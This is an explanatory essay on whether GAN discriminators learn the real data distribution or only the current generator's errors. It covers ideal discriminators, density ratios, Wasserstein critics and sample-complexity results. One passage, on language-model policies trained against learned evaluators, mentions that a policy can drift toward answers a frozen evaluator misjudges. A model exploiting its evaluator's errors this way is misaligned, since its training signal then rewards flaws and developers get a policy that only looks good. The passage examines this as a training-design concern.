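# Do adversarial discriminators learn the target distribution or only the current generator's errors?

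## Generators, discriminators and what "learning the distribution" could mean

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives both real photographs and the generator's pictures and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training the two networks this way is usually called adversarial training, a term also used for a separate technique that hardens classifiers against tampered inputs.

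For several years GANs made the most realistic images of any method. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, have since taken over much of image generation, but adversarial training is still used. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) uses it to compress a many-step diffusion model into a single-step generator. It applies the 2014 GAN losses to many local scores per image instead of one.

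When training ends, people usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator. The discriminator was trained only to separate real photographs from whatever the generator was producing at the time, not to describe them. Still, it processed the real photographs many times, so one might expect it to contain a detailed account of what they are like. The target distribution, p_data, gives the probability of each sort of real example, and p_g is the distribution of the generator's samples. The discriminator may have learned p_data, or only how the current p_g differs from it.

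### One round of training

The discriminator D takes an example x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers ("noise") and returns a sample G(z). One round of the algorithm of Goodfellow and colleagues, with a batch size of 64 picked for illustration, goes like this:

1. Draw 64 real examples from the training set. Draw 64 noise vectors and run them through G to get 64 generated ones.
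2. Label the real examples 1 and the generated ones 0, and run all 128 through D. Adjust D's weights slightly so that its outputs move towards the labels. Leave G alone.
3. Draw fresh noise, generate new samples and run them through the updated D. Now hold D fixed, and adjust G's weights slightly in the direction that raises D's scores.
4. Start again with the new G.

The discriminator's update is ordinary supervised learning. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, notes that it uses the standard cost function for a two-class classifier and differs only in where the two batches come from. If the generator were fixed, training the discriminator would be like training a spam filter, but the generated class changes after every round.

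The generator's update depends on D being differentiable. For each pixel of a generated face, the training program can calculate whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower D's score. It then traces these effects back through G to its weights. The generator therefore gets a direction in which to change, which is much more information than the label "fake".

The generator G never receives a real photograph. As Goodfellow and colleagues observe, the data influence G only through gradients that flow through the discriminator D, so everything G learns about real faces has passed through some version of D. This is probably the best intuitive reason to think that a discriminator must have learned the target distribution. It is weaker than it looks, because the information passed through many thousands of successive versions of D, and each needed to carry only the next correction.

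The discriminator D also gets little training against each version of the generator G. Training D to completion each time would take too much computation, and on a finite training set it would overfit, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternate a few discriminator steps (one in their own experiments) with one generator step. They rely on D staying near its optimum as long as G changes slowly.

### The objective

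Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the whole contest as one objective, V, which adds a term for real examples to a term for generated ones:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G), \qquad V(D,G) = V_{real} + V_{fake}$$

$$V_{real} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}\left[\log D(x)\right]$$

$$V_{fake} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The discriminator tries to raise V, and the generator tries to lower it. In V_real, x ~ p_data means that x is a real example drawn from the target distribution, and E means the average over all such draws. The logarithm of D(x) is 0 when D(x) is 1 and falls without limit as D(x) approaches 0, so this term is high when D gives real examples high scores. In V_fake, z is a noise vector from a fixed, simple distribution p_z, typically a bell curve, and 1 − D(G(z)) is the probability D gives to the sample being fake. max_D means choosing the discriminator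 that makes V as large as possible, and min_G means choosing the generator that makes that maximum as small as possible. Game theorists call this a minimax problem.

Suppose D gives every real face 0.9 and every generated face 0.2. Then V = log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33, compared with 0 for a perfect discriminator. If the generator improves until its faces score 0.6 and D does not change, V drops to about −1.02. If D gives every face 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, V is about −1.39.

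In practice, almost nobody trains the generator on the formula as it stands. Early in training the samples are terrible and D scores them near zero, where log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat and gives the generator hardly any gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. *Generative Adversarial Networks*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that both versions push a sample in the same direction, with a strength of D(G(z)) in the original and 1 − D(G(z)) in the replacement. For a sample that D scores at 0.007, the replacement pushes about 140 times harder. Li and colleagues still use this replacement, known as the "non-saturating" loss.

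The best possible discriminator D under V changes when the generator changes, even if the real photographs stay the same. D's estimate is tied to the density ratio p_data(x)/p_g(x), which is how much more probable x is under the target than under the generator. V doesn't require D to describe the real data on its own. *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of the Princeton lecture notes *Theory of Deep Learning*, contrasts this changing objective with the fixed objectives used to train diffusion models and language models.

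### Models trained by likelihood

A likelihood-based model trains without a discriminator. It assigns a probability to every possible example, and training adjusts its weights to give the real examples as much probability as possible, by maximising the sum of log p_model(x) over the training examples x. Since the probabilities of all possible examples must add up to one, raising them in one place lowers them somewhere else. A language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) puts most major model families in the likelihood-based category. Language models and normalizing flows (chains of invertible transformations) compute the likelihood exactly, while variational autoencoders and diffusion models maximise a lower bound on it. GANs are the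 exception because a GAN generator produces samples but no value for p_g(x), which is why Goodfellow classifies it as an "implicit" model. Such a model has to learn by comparing its samples with the data. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) splits this process into two steps: estimating how the samples differ from the data, which the discriminator does in a GAN, and using that estimate to adjust the model.

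Even for likelihood-based models, "learning the distribution" has no single clear meaning. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) illustrates this with a mixture that draws from an excellent image model 1% of the time and outputs random static the other 99%. The mixture gives any real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most log 100, about 4.6. Log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands even for images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the mixture still scores very well on likelihood although nearly everything it draws is static.

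Computing probabilities and producing samples are separate skills. Tewari reviews the theory, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and colleagues. For some families of distributions, a learner can efficiently find a good sampler even though, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient program can compute the probabilities. Moni Naor constructed a family for which sampling appears to be the harder task. In practice, researchers have blurred the two. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) argues that, as likelihood estimates lost credibility, researchers judged models by sample quality alone and drifted, mostly without noticing, from learning the distribution to making attractive images. Attractive images are weak evidence that a generator has learned the distribution, because it can draw flawless faces of only a few kinds, a failure called mode collapse.

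### Four claims

"The discriminator learns the target distribution" can therefore mean at least four things:

1. Someone who may query the discriminator on any input could compute the target distribution from its outputs.
2. The discriminator's scores rank new examples by realism, even when the examples come from a source it was not trained on.
3. The discriminator's internal features carry knowledge of the real data.
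4. The training process as a whole learns the target, although no single discriminator holds it.

Computing the distribution from the outputs is the most demanding of these. A commenter in the forum thread *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* wanted to see work that tries to do it "from D alone". "Alone" matters because even if D supplies a good estimate of the density ratio, recovering p_data requires multiplying that ratio by p_g, which has to be known separately. A version of the claim that also allows use of the generator is much easier to satisfy, but it attributes less to the discriminator.

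A discriminator could learn to rank images by realism without learning their probabilities. This could be tested by showing a trained discriminator images from a different generator and checking whether its ranking agrees with people's. Anyone who reuses a discriminator as a general quality filter after training is assuming that it can rank images this way.

The claim about features concerns the intermediate values from which a discriminator computes its score. These may encode eyes, fur or brushstrokes even if the score is useless outside adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that such features could help classifiers when labelled data are scarce. The natural test is to freeze the discriminator, train a small classifier on its features, and compare the classifier's accuracy with that of one trained on features from an untrained network of the same architecture.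 A good result would be little evidence that the score itself is useful outside adversarial training.

Under the last claim, the knowledge lies outside the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which p_g equals p_data and D(x) is 1/2 for every x. So when training has fully succeeded, the discriminator gives every input the same score, and its scores contain none of what the process has learned about faces.

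Suppose a new cashier has never seen the local banknotes. Every evening the shop's owner gives her a stack of notes, half of them real and half made by a forger he has hired, then tells her which were which. The forger finds out what gave his notes away. In the first week the paper is too smooth, and she learns to judge by touch. He buys better paper. Then his green ink is too yellow, and she learns to check the green. By the tenth week he has fixed both, and she judges by the edge of the hologram and no longer checks the paper.

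When a generator matches the target distribution, the discriminator's outputs don't reveal that distribution. If one kind of example is five times as common as another in both the real and generated data, the discriminator is equally unsure about both kinds, so its outputs carry no trace of the proportion. It can also misjudge unfamiliar inputs, accepting a crude fake unlike the generator's or rejecting a real example with unusual damage. Yet the features it learned in training can help it quickly learn a new task, such as sorting real examples into categories. The generator can also retain what it learned from the discriminator's earlier corrections, including those the discriminator no longer applies.

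The cashier could have kept checking the paper and caught the tourist, or the forger could have given up on fifties and learned to forge only some denominations. We need evidence to tell which version of the story neural networks resemble, and the answer may differ from one claim to the next.

The question matters outside image generation because developers now run the same loop on language models. Here the generator is a policy, a model that writes answers or chooses actions and is rewarded for them. The discriminator is one kind of evaluator, meaning any learned model whose score trains a policy. In *GLARE* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one language model continues a meeting transcript while a second learns to rank the real continuation above the first model's attempts. The second model's score is the first one's reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a discriminator that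 labels human answers 1 and model answers 0, as in a GAN. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) also keeps refitting its discriminator while the policy trains. A frozen evaluator, one whose weights no longer change, keeps misjudging the same kinds of answers, and a policy can drift toward those answers during training. A co-trained evaluator at least has a chance to correct these errors.

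A developer who only wants a well-behaved policy at the end of training needs the training process to work, whatever the final evaluator has learned. If the developer also plans to use the evaluator to judge other models, its scores have to correctly rank outputs it was never trained on. Huang and colleagues warn against using their own discriminator this way, writing that its score is not a "calibrated, policy-independent measure of response quality".

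## What an ideal discriminator computes

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the exact score that a discriminator would give every input if it were trained against a frozen generator with unlimited data, computing power and network capacity. Real discriminators fall short of this ideal, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimization models, warns that the analysis breaks down for finite networks and finite samples. The ideal case is still useful because if a perfect discriminator's scores omit some fact about the target distribution, training a real one for longer won't recover it.

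### The best score for a single input

The objective V is an average, so we can split it into the contributions of individual inputs. An input x turns up among the real examples with probability p_data(x), and each time it adds log D(x) to V. It turns up among the generated examples with probability p_g(x), and each time it adds log(1 − D(x)). Its total contribution is

$$p_{data}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

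A discriminator with unlimited capacity can choose D(x) for each x without disturbing its score for any other input. Maximising V therefore means maximising this expression one input at a time. Raising D(x) by a tiny amount gains p_data(x)/D(x) per unit in the first term and loses p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)) per unit in the second. At the best value the gain equals the loss, which gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

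An ideal discriminator uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that an example is real. If a picture appears three times as often among the real examples as among an equal number of generated ones, the best score for it is 0.75.

Dividing D*(x) by 1 − D*(x) gives the density ratio, p_data(x)/p_g(x). Most discriminators compute a raw number, the logit, and then convert it to a value between 0 and 1. Dive into Deep Learning shows that the ideal logit is the logarithm of the density ratio. It is zero where real and generated examples are equally common, positive where real ones are more common, and negative where generated ones are more common. The discriminator arrives at this ratio without being given either density.

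An ideal discriminator can give a high score to an input that is rare in the real data. Suppose real examples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and generated ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The textbook's formula then gives a logit of 2(1 − x). At x = 0, the most common real value, D* is 0.88. At x = −5 it is 0.999994, although real examples are about 270,000 times rarer there than at 0. The score is so high because it depends only on the ratio of the two densities, and generated examples are even rarer there than real ones. Searching for the input with the highest score would therefore lead further and further to the left, away from nearly all the data.

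Some inputs never occur in either distribution. For these inputs, both terms of the expression are zero, so their scores don't affect V, and Goodfellow and colleagues therefore leave D* undefined there. For example, if no real or generated photograph looks anything like a child's crayon drawing, an ideal discriminator could give the drawing a score of 0.01 or 0.99.

### Four kinds of picture

In a simple example, 40% of the photographs in a collection show dogs, 30% cats, 20% horses and 10% owls. We assume that generated photographs of each animal are indistinguishable from real ones, so a generator can get only the proportions wrong.

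| | Dogs | Cats | Horses | Owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Generator that makes only dogs and cats | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal scores against it | 0.40 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| Generator that makes too many horses and owls | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ideal scores against it | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Generator that matches the photographs | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
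| Ideal scores against it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the generator makes only dogs and cats, the ideal discriminator gives horses and owls the same score of 1, although horses are twice as common as owls. It gives the lowest score to dogs, the most common animal in the collection.

Now the generator learns to make horses and owls, but makes too many of them. The discriminator's score for a horse drops from 1 to 0.40 and its score for a dog rises from 0.40 to 0.67, although the photographs haven't changed. The scores now rank the animals by how common they are, but only because the generator makes too many of the rare ones. Somebody who examined only this discriminator might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it had learned the proportions. The ranking disappears once the generator gets the proportions right.

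With the ideal discriminator, V measures how far apart the two distributions are. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and log 2, or about 0.69, for distributions with no overlap. The divergence is about 0.12 for the generator of dogs and cats and about 0.05 for the generator that overproduces horses and owls. This single number is useful for comparing the two distributions, but it contains no information about horses in particular.

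The scores can also fail to guide the generator towards what it is missing. Dive into Deep Learning works out a case with two equally common, non-overlapping groups of real examples, where the generator reproduces one group perfectly and never produces the other. The ideal discriminator gives 1 to examples in the missing group and 1/3 to examples in the group that the generator covers. Since every generated sample scores 1/3, nudging a sample doesn't change its score, and the gradient is zero. Only the scores for inputs that the generator never makes reveal that a group is missing.

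### Recovering the target from the pair

Rearranging the formula for D* gives

$$p_{data}(x) = p_g(x)\cdot\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}$$

For the generator of dogs and cats, this gives 0.6 × 0.40/0.60 = 0.4 for dogs and 0.4 × 0.43/0.57 = 0.3 for cats, both correct. For horses it gives zero times infinity, which is undefined. We can infer that horses and owls together make up the remaining 30%, but not each one's share.

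Without p_g, we can't recover even the share of dogs. A different collection could have 20% dogs, 52.5% cats and the remaining 27.5% split between horses and owls in any proportion. If a generator makes 30% dogs and 70% cats, the ideal scores for this collection are again 0.40, 0.43, 1 and 1. The same discriminator is therefore ideal for both collections, and for endless others, so we can't work out the target from its scores alone. In this most demanding sense, the discriminator does not learn the target distribution, even with unlimited data.

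Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* that a generator and its ideal discriminator together determine the target distribution exactly, however poor the generator is, provided that the generator's distribution and the target cover the same inputs. The target is p_g(x) multiplied by e^{d(x)}, where p_g(x) is the generator's density and d(x) is the discriminator's logit. The generator gives a rough approximation of the target and the discriminator corrects it at each input, so neither describes the target well on its own.

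A GAN generator produces only samples, so a user can't compute a photograph's probability from the generator and discriminator, but can draw samples and weight each one by D/(1 − D). Out of 1,000 generated pictures of dogs and cats, the 600 dogs would count as 400 and the 400 cats as 300. Several methods use this weighting to improve a trained GAN's output. If a known, fixed distribution replaces the generator, its density can be multiplied by D/(1 − D) directly. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes how noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique, recovers the target density this way.

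The weights in the animal example add up to 700 instead of 1,000 because the generator misses 30% of the collection. In practice, such a shortfall is hard to interpret, since an imperfect discriminator also changes the total. Che and colleagues rescale the weights so that the probabilities add up to one, which here would give 57% dogs and 43% cats. They acknowledge that groups of examples missing from the generator's output stay missing from the corrected distribution. As a partial remedy, they add a little random noise to the output, which technically lets the generator produce any picture. This helps with samples that are slightly off, but small random changes to pixels will practically never turn a cat into a horse.

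### When the two distributions barely overlap

The recovery formula requires real and generated examples to overlap, and real and generated images may barely overlap. A 64 by 64 colour picture consists of 12,288 numbers. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can reach only a very thin slice of all such pictures, somewhat like a sheet of paper in a room. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved a version of this for standard network designs and cited evidence that real images also lie on a thin sheet. Two sheets placed at random in a room may cross along a line, but a line has no area. Likewise, the images common to both distributions would have a total probability of zero.

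Under these conditions, there is a perfect discriminator that gives 1 to practically every real image and 0 to practically every generated one. As with the horses and owls, common and rare real images now get the same score, and the density ratio is infinite for all of them. The proof for fully separate distributions constructs such a discriminator by assigning 1 to everything close to the real images and 0 to everything close to the generated ones. Between these two regions it can take any values, so many different discriminators are equally ideal, and they may disagree completely about images from another source.

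The Jensen–Shannon divergence then stays at log 2 no matter how close the sheets are. By this measure, a generator whose faces differ from real ones by an invisible tint is as far from the target as a generator of random static.

Arjovsky and Bottou tested how easily a network finds a perfect separation. They trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze its generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. This happened even with the generator from 25 passes, whose samples looked remarkably good. The experiment can't prove that the real and generated distributions have no overlap, but the divergence can be close to its maximum even if they do overlap. Dive into Deep Learning calculates that for two bell curves, which overlap everywhere, the divergence is within 0.0001 of its maximum when their centres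 are eight standard deviations apart.

In theory, the ideal logit contains the exact density ratio even when two bell curves are far apart, but that ratio is hard to learn from samples. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers curves centred at m and −m, for which the correct logit is 2m times x. If m is 3 and we draw 100 samples from each curve, then more than three-quarters of the time every sample from the right-hand curve will be positive and every sample from the left-hand curve negative. A steeper slope then always fits the samples better, so training pushes the slope towards infinity although the correct value is 6. A classifier with a slope of 6 and one with a slope of 600 sort these samples identically, so perfect accuracy is almost no evidence that the density ratio is right.

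*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) named this the "density-chasm" problem and found that exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly. It proposed constructing intermediate distributions, training a classifier on each neighbouring pair and multiplying the resulting ratios together. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier then has to score inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Classification Diffusion Models* gives much the same explanation for why the method fails on data more complicated than handwritten digits. So a classifier trained on two distributions is reliable only for inputs that resemble them, even when it is trained specifically to estimate a density ratio.

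Developers can avoid a perfect discriminator by stopping its training early, and they generally need to under the original GAN loss. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, with this loss, the generator's gradient shrinks to zero as the discriminator approaches the perfect one. A discriminator that trains a generator well under this loss is therefore some distance from the ideal. Developers can also add random noise to both the real and the generated images so that their distributions overlap. The generator then learns to match the noisy data, so developers have to reduce the noise gradually during training.

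Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, points out that confident scores on real examples can also make a discriminator learn mostly from generated ones. In the discriminator's update, each real example has a weight of 1 − D(x) and each generated example a weight of D(x). If real photographs score 0.99 and the generator has just improved enough for its samples to score 0.9, the samples have 90 times as much influence on the update as the photographs. In the extreme case, Jolicoeur-Martineau argues, the discriminator stops learning what makes data real and trains entirely on the fakes. This requires real scores to stay high while generated scores rise, which might happen if the two sets don't overlap or if the network is very large. The argument is based on the gradient formula, not on measurements of what discriminators retain. The proposed fix is to train on the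 difference between the score of a real example and the score of a generated one, so that neither kind can lose its influence on the update while the other keeps it.

### Wasserstein critics

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, dealt with the lack of overlap by having the discriminator estimate the Wasserstein distance instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least average distance one would have to carry the earth to turn one pile into the other. In the paper's example, the real data lie along a vertical line and the generated data along a parallel line a distance θ away. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero, whereas the Wasserstein distance is θ and so shrinks steadily as the generator improves.

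Finding the cheapest way to move the earth is intractable for images. A theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality provides another route to the same number:

$$W(p_{data}, p_g) = \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

Here f gives each input a score, and the formula uses the f with the largest gap between the average score of real examples and that of generated ones. The function must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of two inputs differ by at most the distance between the inputs. Without this limit, the gap could be arbitrarily large. In a Wasserstein GAN, a neural network called the critic serves as f.

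A critic's score can be any real number and isn't a probability, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) notes that a score near 1 no longer means "real" and a score near 0 no longer means "fake". Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the gap between the average scores of real and generated samples, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

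The ideal critic still depends on both distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that if all the real data are at 0 on a line and all the generated data are at some point to the right, f(x) = −x is an ideal critic, so scores rise towards the left. If the generator overshoots and its data end up to the left of 0, f(x) = x becomes ideal and the order of the scores reverses, although the real data haven't moved.

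Knowing p_g is enough to recover the real distribution from an ideal ordinary discriminator, but not from an ideal critic. Che and colleagues give an example in which all the generated data is at −1 and all the real data is at some positive number a. The critic f(x) = x is ideal for every such a, so it gives the direction in which the generator should move but not where it should stop. The distance between the two distributions, a + 1, would reveal a, but computing it requires averaging the critic's scores over the real data.

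That example has no overlap, so the recovery formula for an ordinary discriminator would fail there too. The animal example shows that recovery from a critic can fail even with overlap. If every kind of animal is one unit away from every other kind, an ideal critic for the generator that makes too many horses and owls gives 1 to dogs and cats and 0 to horses and owls. It would give the same scores if the collection had 30% dogs, 50% cats, 10% horses and 10% owls. The critic's scores here show only which animals the generator makes too rarely, whereas the ordinary discriminator's output also shows by what factor.

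In return, the critic gives a usable gradient where an ordinary discriminator gives none. Arjovsky and colleagues trained both to optimality on two separated bell curves. The discriminator's scores flattened out, while the critic's formed a nearly straight slope between the curves. They concluded that developers can and should train the critic as far as possible, and reported that its estimate of the distance tracked the quality of the generated images.

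In later tests, that estimate was much less accurate. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) computed the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs, which was 41.21. They then trained critics on the two sets for 300,000 updates, using a popular method that penalises slopes steeper or shallower than 1. After they corrected for the critics' actual steepness, the estimates were roughly a tenth of the exact distance. This task was easier than real training, where a critic typically gets at most ten updates before the generator changes. When they also trained a generator, on a two-dimensional problem with eight clusters, the true distance at the end was 6.92 times the estimate.

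Stanczuk and colleagues also found that the critic's loss on images of faces didn't fall as the faces improved. They say this is because the loss reflects how well the generator is doing against its current critic rather than the distance to the real data. This seems to contradict the earlier report that the estimate tracks image quality, though the two papers limited the critic's slope in different ways.

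Estimating the Wasserstein distance more accurately made the generated images worse. A different training method came very close to the true distance between each batch of real faces and each batch of generated ones, but its generator produced blurry faces. One reason is that a batch represents a distribution poorly. Extrapolating from tests on a simple 20-dimensional bell curve, Stanczuk and colleagues estimated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10^20 samples. The other reason is that the usual Wasserstein distance compares images pixel by pixel. By this measure, a batch that repeats one average face is closer to a batch of real faces than a second batch of real faces is, so an accurate critic would reward a generator for producing the average face. Stanczuk and colleagues suspect that Wasserstein GANs succeed because of the limit on the critic's slope, which also improved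 ordinary GANs in their experiments.

In *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) tested whether a critic's gradient can be right even when its estimate of the distance is wrong. They constructed pairs of distributions, including distributions over images, for which they knew both the exact distance and the ideal critic's gradient. None of the popular methods computed the distance accurately in high dimensions, but many approximated the gradient reasonably well. I think this best explains how critics that estimate distance so poorly can train good generators. The generator's update uses only the critic's gradient at the generated samples, so a critic can train the generator well even if its scores for real photographs are badly wrong.

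## What a finite discriminator trained on finite data can tell apart

An ideal discriminator gives every input a score of 1/2 only when the generator matches the target distribution. A real discriminator has a limited number of weights, so it may fail to detect that a generator produces only a small part of the target's variety. It also trains on a limited number of real examples, so it may learn to recognise those and reject new ones.

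### How few samples can fool a network

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied all the discriminators that one architecture with p weights can produce. They measured how far apart two distributions look to this set:

$$d(p_{data}, p_g) = \max_{D}\; \left|\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[D(x)]\right|$$

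This "neural net distance" is the largest difference that any discriminator in the set can produce between the average scores of real and generated examples. They proved that a generator can keep this distance below ε while producing only on the order of (p log p)/ε² distinct samples.

The generator in the proof draws m real examples from the target once, then repeats them at random forever. Any single discriminator's average score over those m examples is probably close to its average over the whole target, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is usually close to the whole electorate. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and m is 1,000, the chance that the two averages differ by more than 0.1 is at most about 4 in a billion. So in a fixed set of a million discriminators, very probably none could separate the sample from the target by more than 0.1. With 2,000 examples, the same is true of a set of 10^15.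 The required sample size therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of discriminators.

Weights vary continuously, so the architecture can produce infinitely many discriminators. Arora and colleagues assume that a small change in the weights changes the scores only slightly, so they can check only the points of a fine grid over the possible weights. The logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly p log p, which gives the formula.

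Extra training data doesn't help the discriminator here, because even with unlimited real examples it has only p weights, and no setting of them can tell the repeated sample from the target. Arora and colleagues also showed that a mixture of a limited number of generators can reach an approximate equilibrium, in which the discriminator scores everything 1/2 and can hardly do better. Scores of 1/2 everywhere from a finite discriminator therefore don't prove that the generator has learned the target.

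The theorem shows that such a generator exists, but not that training finds it. It also doesn't imply that the generator copies the training set, since the m examples could be real ones from outside that set. For a discriminator with 10 million weights and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives an m of a billion, before including the logarithm and an unspecified constant. A much smaller set might also fool the discriminator, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

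### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many distinct images real generators produce, called the support size. Their test uses the birthday paradox, which is that among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. In general, s random draws from N equally likely possibilities contain a repeat with probability about 1 − e^(−s²/2N). This probability is one half when N is about 0.72 s², which Arora and Zhang round up to s².

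Two generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, so the test counts near-duplicates. A program picks the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person decides whether any pair shows the same image. The experimenters repeat this with new batches to find the batch size at which duplicates appear in half the batches.

The frequency of duplicates in batches of generated images can be used to estimate how many distinct images a GAN can produce. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Squaring the batch size suggests about 160,000 distinct faces, while the more exact birthday-problem formula gives about 115,000. Batches of 640 contained a duplicate 90% of the time, which implies about 89,000 by the same formula. All three estimates are smaller than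 the training set. But the duplicated faces looked different from the nearest training photographs, so the generator had lost variety without simply memorizing.

| Generator | Images | Batch size for duplicates half the time | Implied support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN (a mixture of three generators) | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI (also trains an encoder from images to noise) | Faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
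| Stacked GAN | Cars or frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN | Cats or trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships | 500 | 250,000 |

The Stacked GAN was trained on CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 small images in each category, so the cars and frogs it generated were less varied than those in the data. Tests on two other models were inconclusive. A DCGAN trained on bedrooms produced the same corrupted pattern in about 5% of its images, and its most similar clean images weren't duplicates. Faces from a variational autoencoder, which trains without a discriminator, were too blurry to compare.

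*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the birthday theorem assumes equally likely outcomes. A generator that produces one image 10% of the time would probably repeat it within 20 samples, even if it never repeated any other image. Arora and Zhang acknowledge this but argue that such uneven output would itself be a failure.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a duplicate. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced the human judge with a face-recognition network and estimated a support of about 60,000 for a generator trained on 20,000 faces. Face recognition is designed to match different photographs of the same person. CelebA shows about 11,000 people, so a perfect matcher would estimate the support of the real photographs at 11,000 or less. This kind of estimate is therefore not comparable with one based on near-identical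 pictures.

Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The implied support grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size, as the theorem suggests, and then levelled off, though they call the experiment crude. The theorem doesn't explain why the supports were so small. Even for a discriminator with only a million weights, it gives a support of 100 million, several hundred times what they measured for DCGAN. Finite capacity may have contributed, but something else probably reduced the variety too.

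### Three replies to the theorem

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proved in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* that, for any two different distributions, some discriminator consisting of a single neuron can in principle tell them apart. If the neuron's average output were the same on real and generated examples for every setting of its weights, the averages would also be equal for every weighted sum of such neurons. These sums can approximate any continuous function, so the two distributions would have to be identical.

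This is compatible with the theorem of Arora and colleagues, which concerns a gap smaller than ε, whereas the single-neuron result requires a gap of exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues also showed that, for one common type of neuron, a gap of g bounds a standard distance between the distributions by roughly g^(2/(d+3)), where d is how many numbers make up an example. If g is 0.001 and d is 1, the bound is about 0.03. For a 64 by 64 colour picture, d is 12,288 and the bound is about 0.999, so the same gap guarantees almost nothing.

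A larger set of discriminators gives a stronger guarantee, but it also makes the gap measured on the training examples a less reliable estimate of the gap on the full target distribution. Zhang and colleagues showed that this error depends on the discriminators and the number of examples, regardless of the generator's size. The designer therefore needs a set large enough to detect important differences but small enough to avoid fitting random features of the training sample.

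Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, argue that a discriminator only needs to detect the fakes that its particular generator can produce. If a generator can make only bell curves, for example, the discriminator only needs to detect a wrong centre or a wrong spread, and single neurons are enough for that. The generator that repeats m fixed examples is ruled out here because its output isn't a bell curve.

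Bai and colleagues extended the argument to generators that are invertible neural networks, meaning that each output comes from exactly one noise vector. A network with one more layer than the generator can compute the logarithm of the generator's density. Their discriminators compute the difference between two of these logarithms, which is the logarithm of the density ratio. If no such discriminator can separate the real examples from the generated ones, the two distributions are close in Wasserstein distance, so the generator can't be missing much of the target. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with the dimension instead of exponentially. The main guarantee assumes that some setting of the generator's weights reproduces the target exactly and that training makes the generated examples hard for these discriminators to separate from real ones, but neither is certain for photographs.

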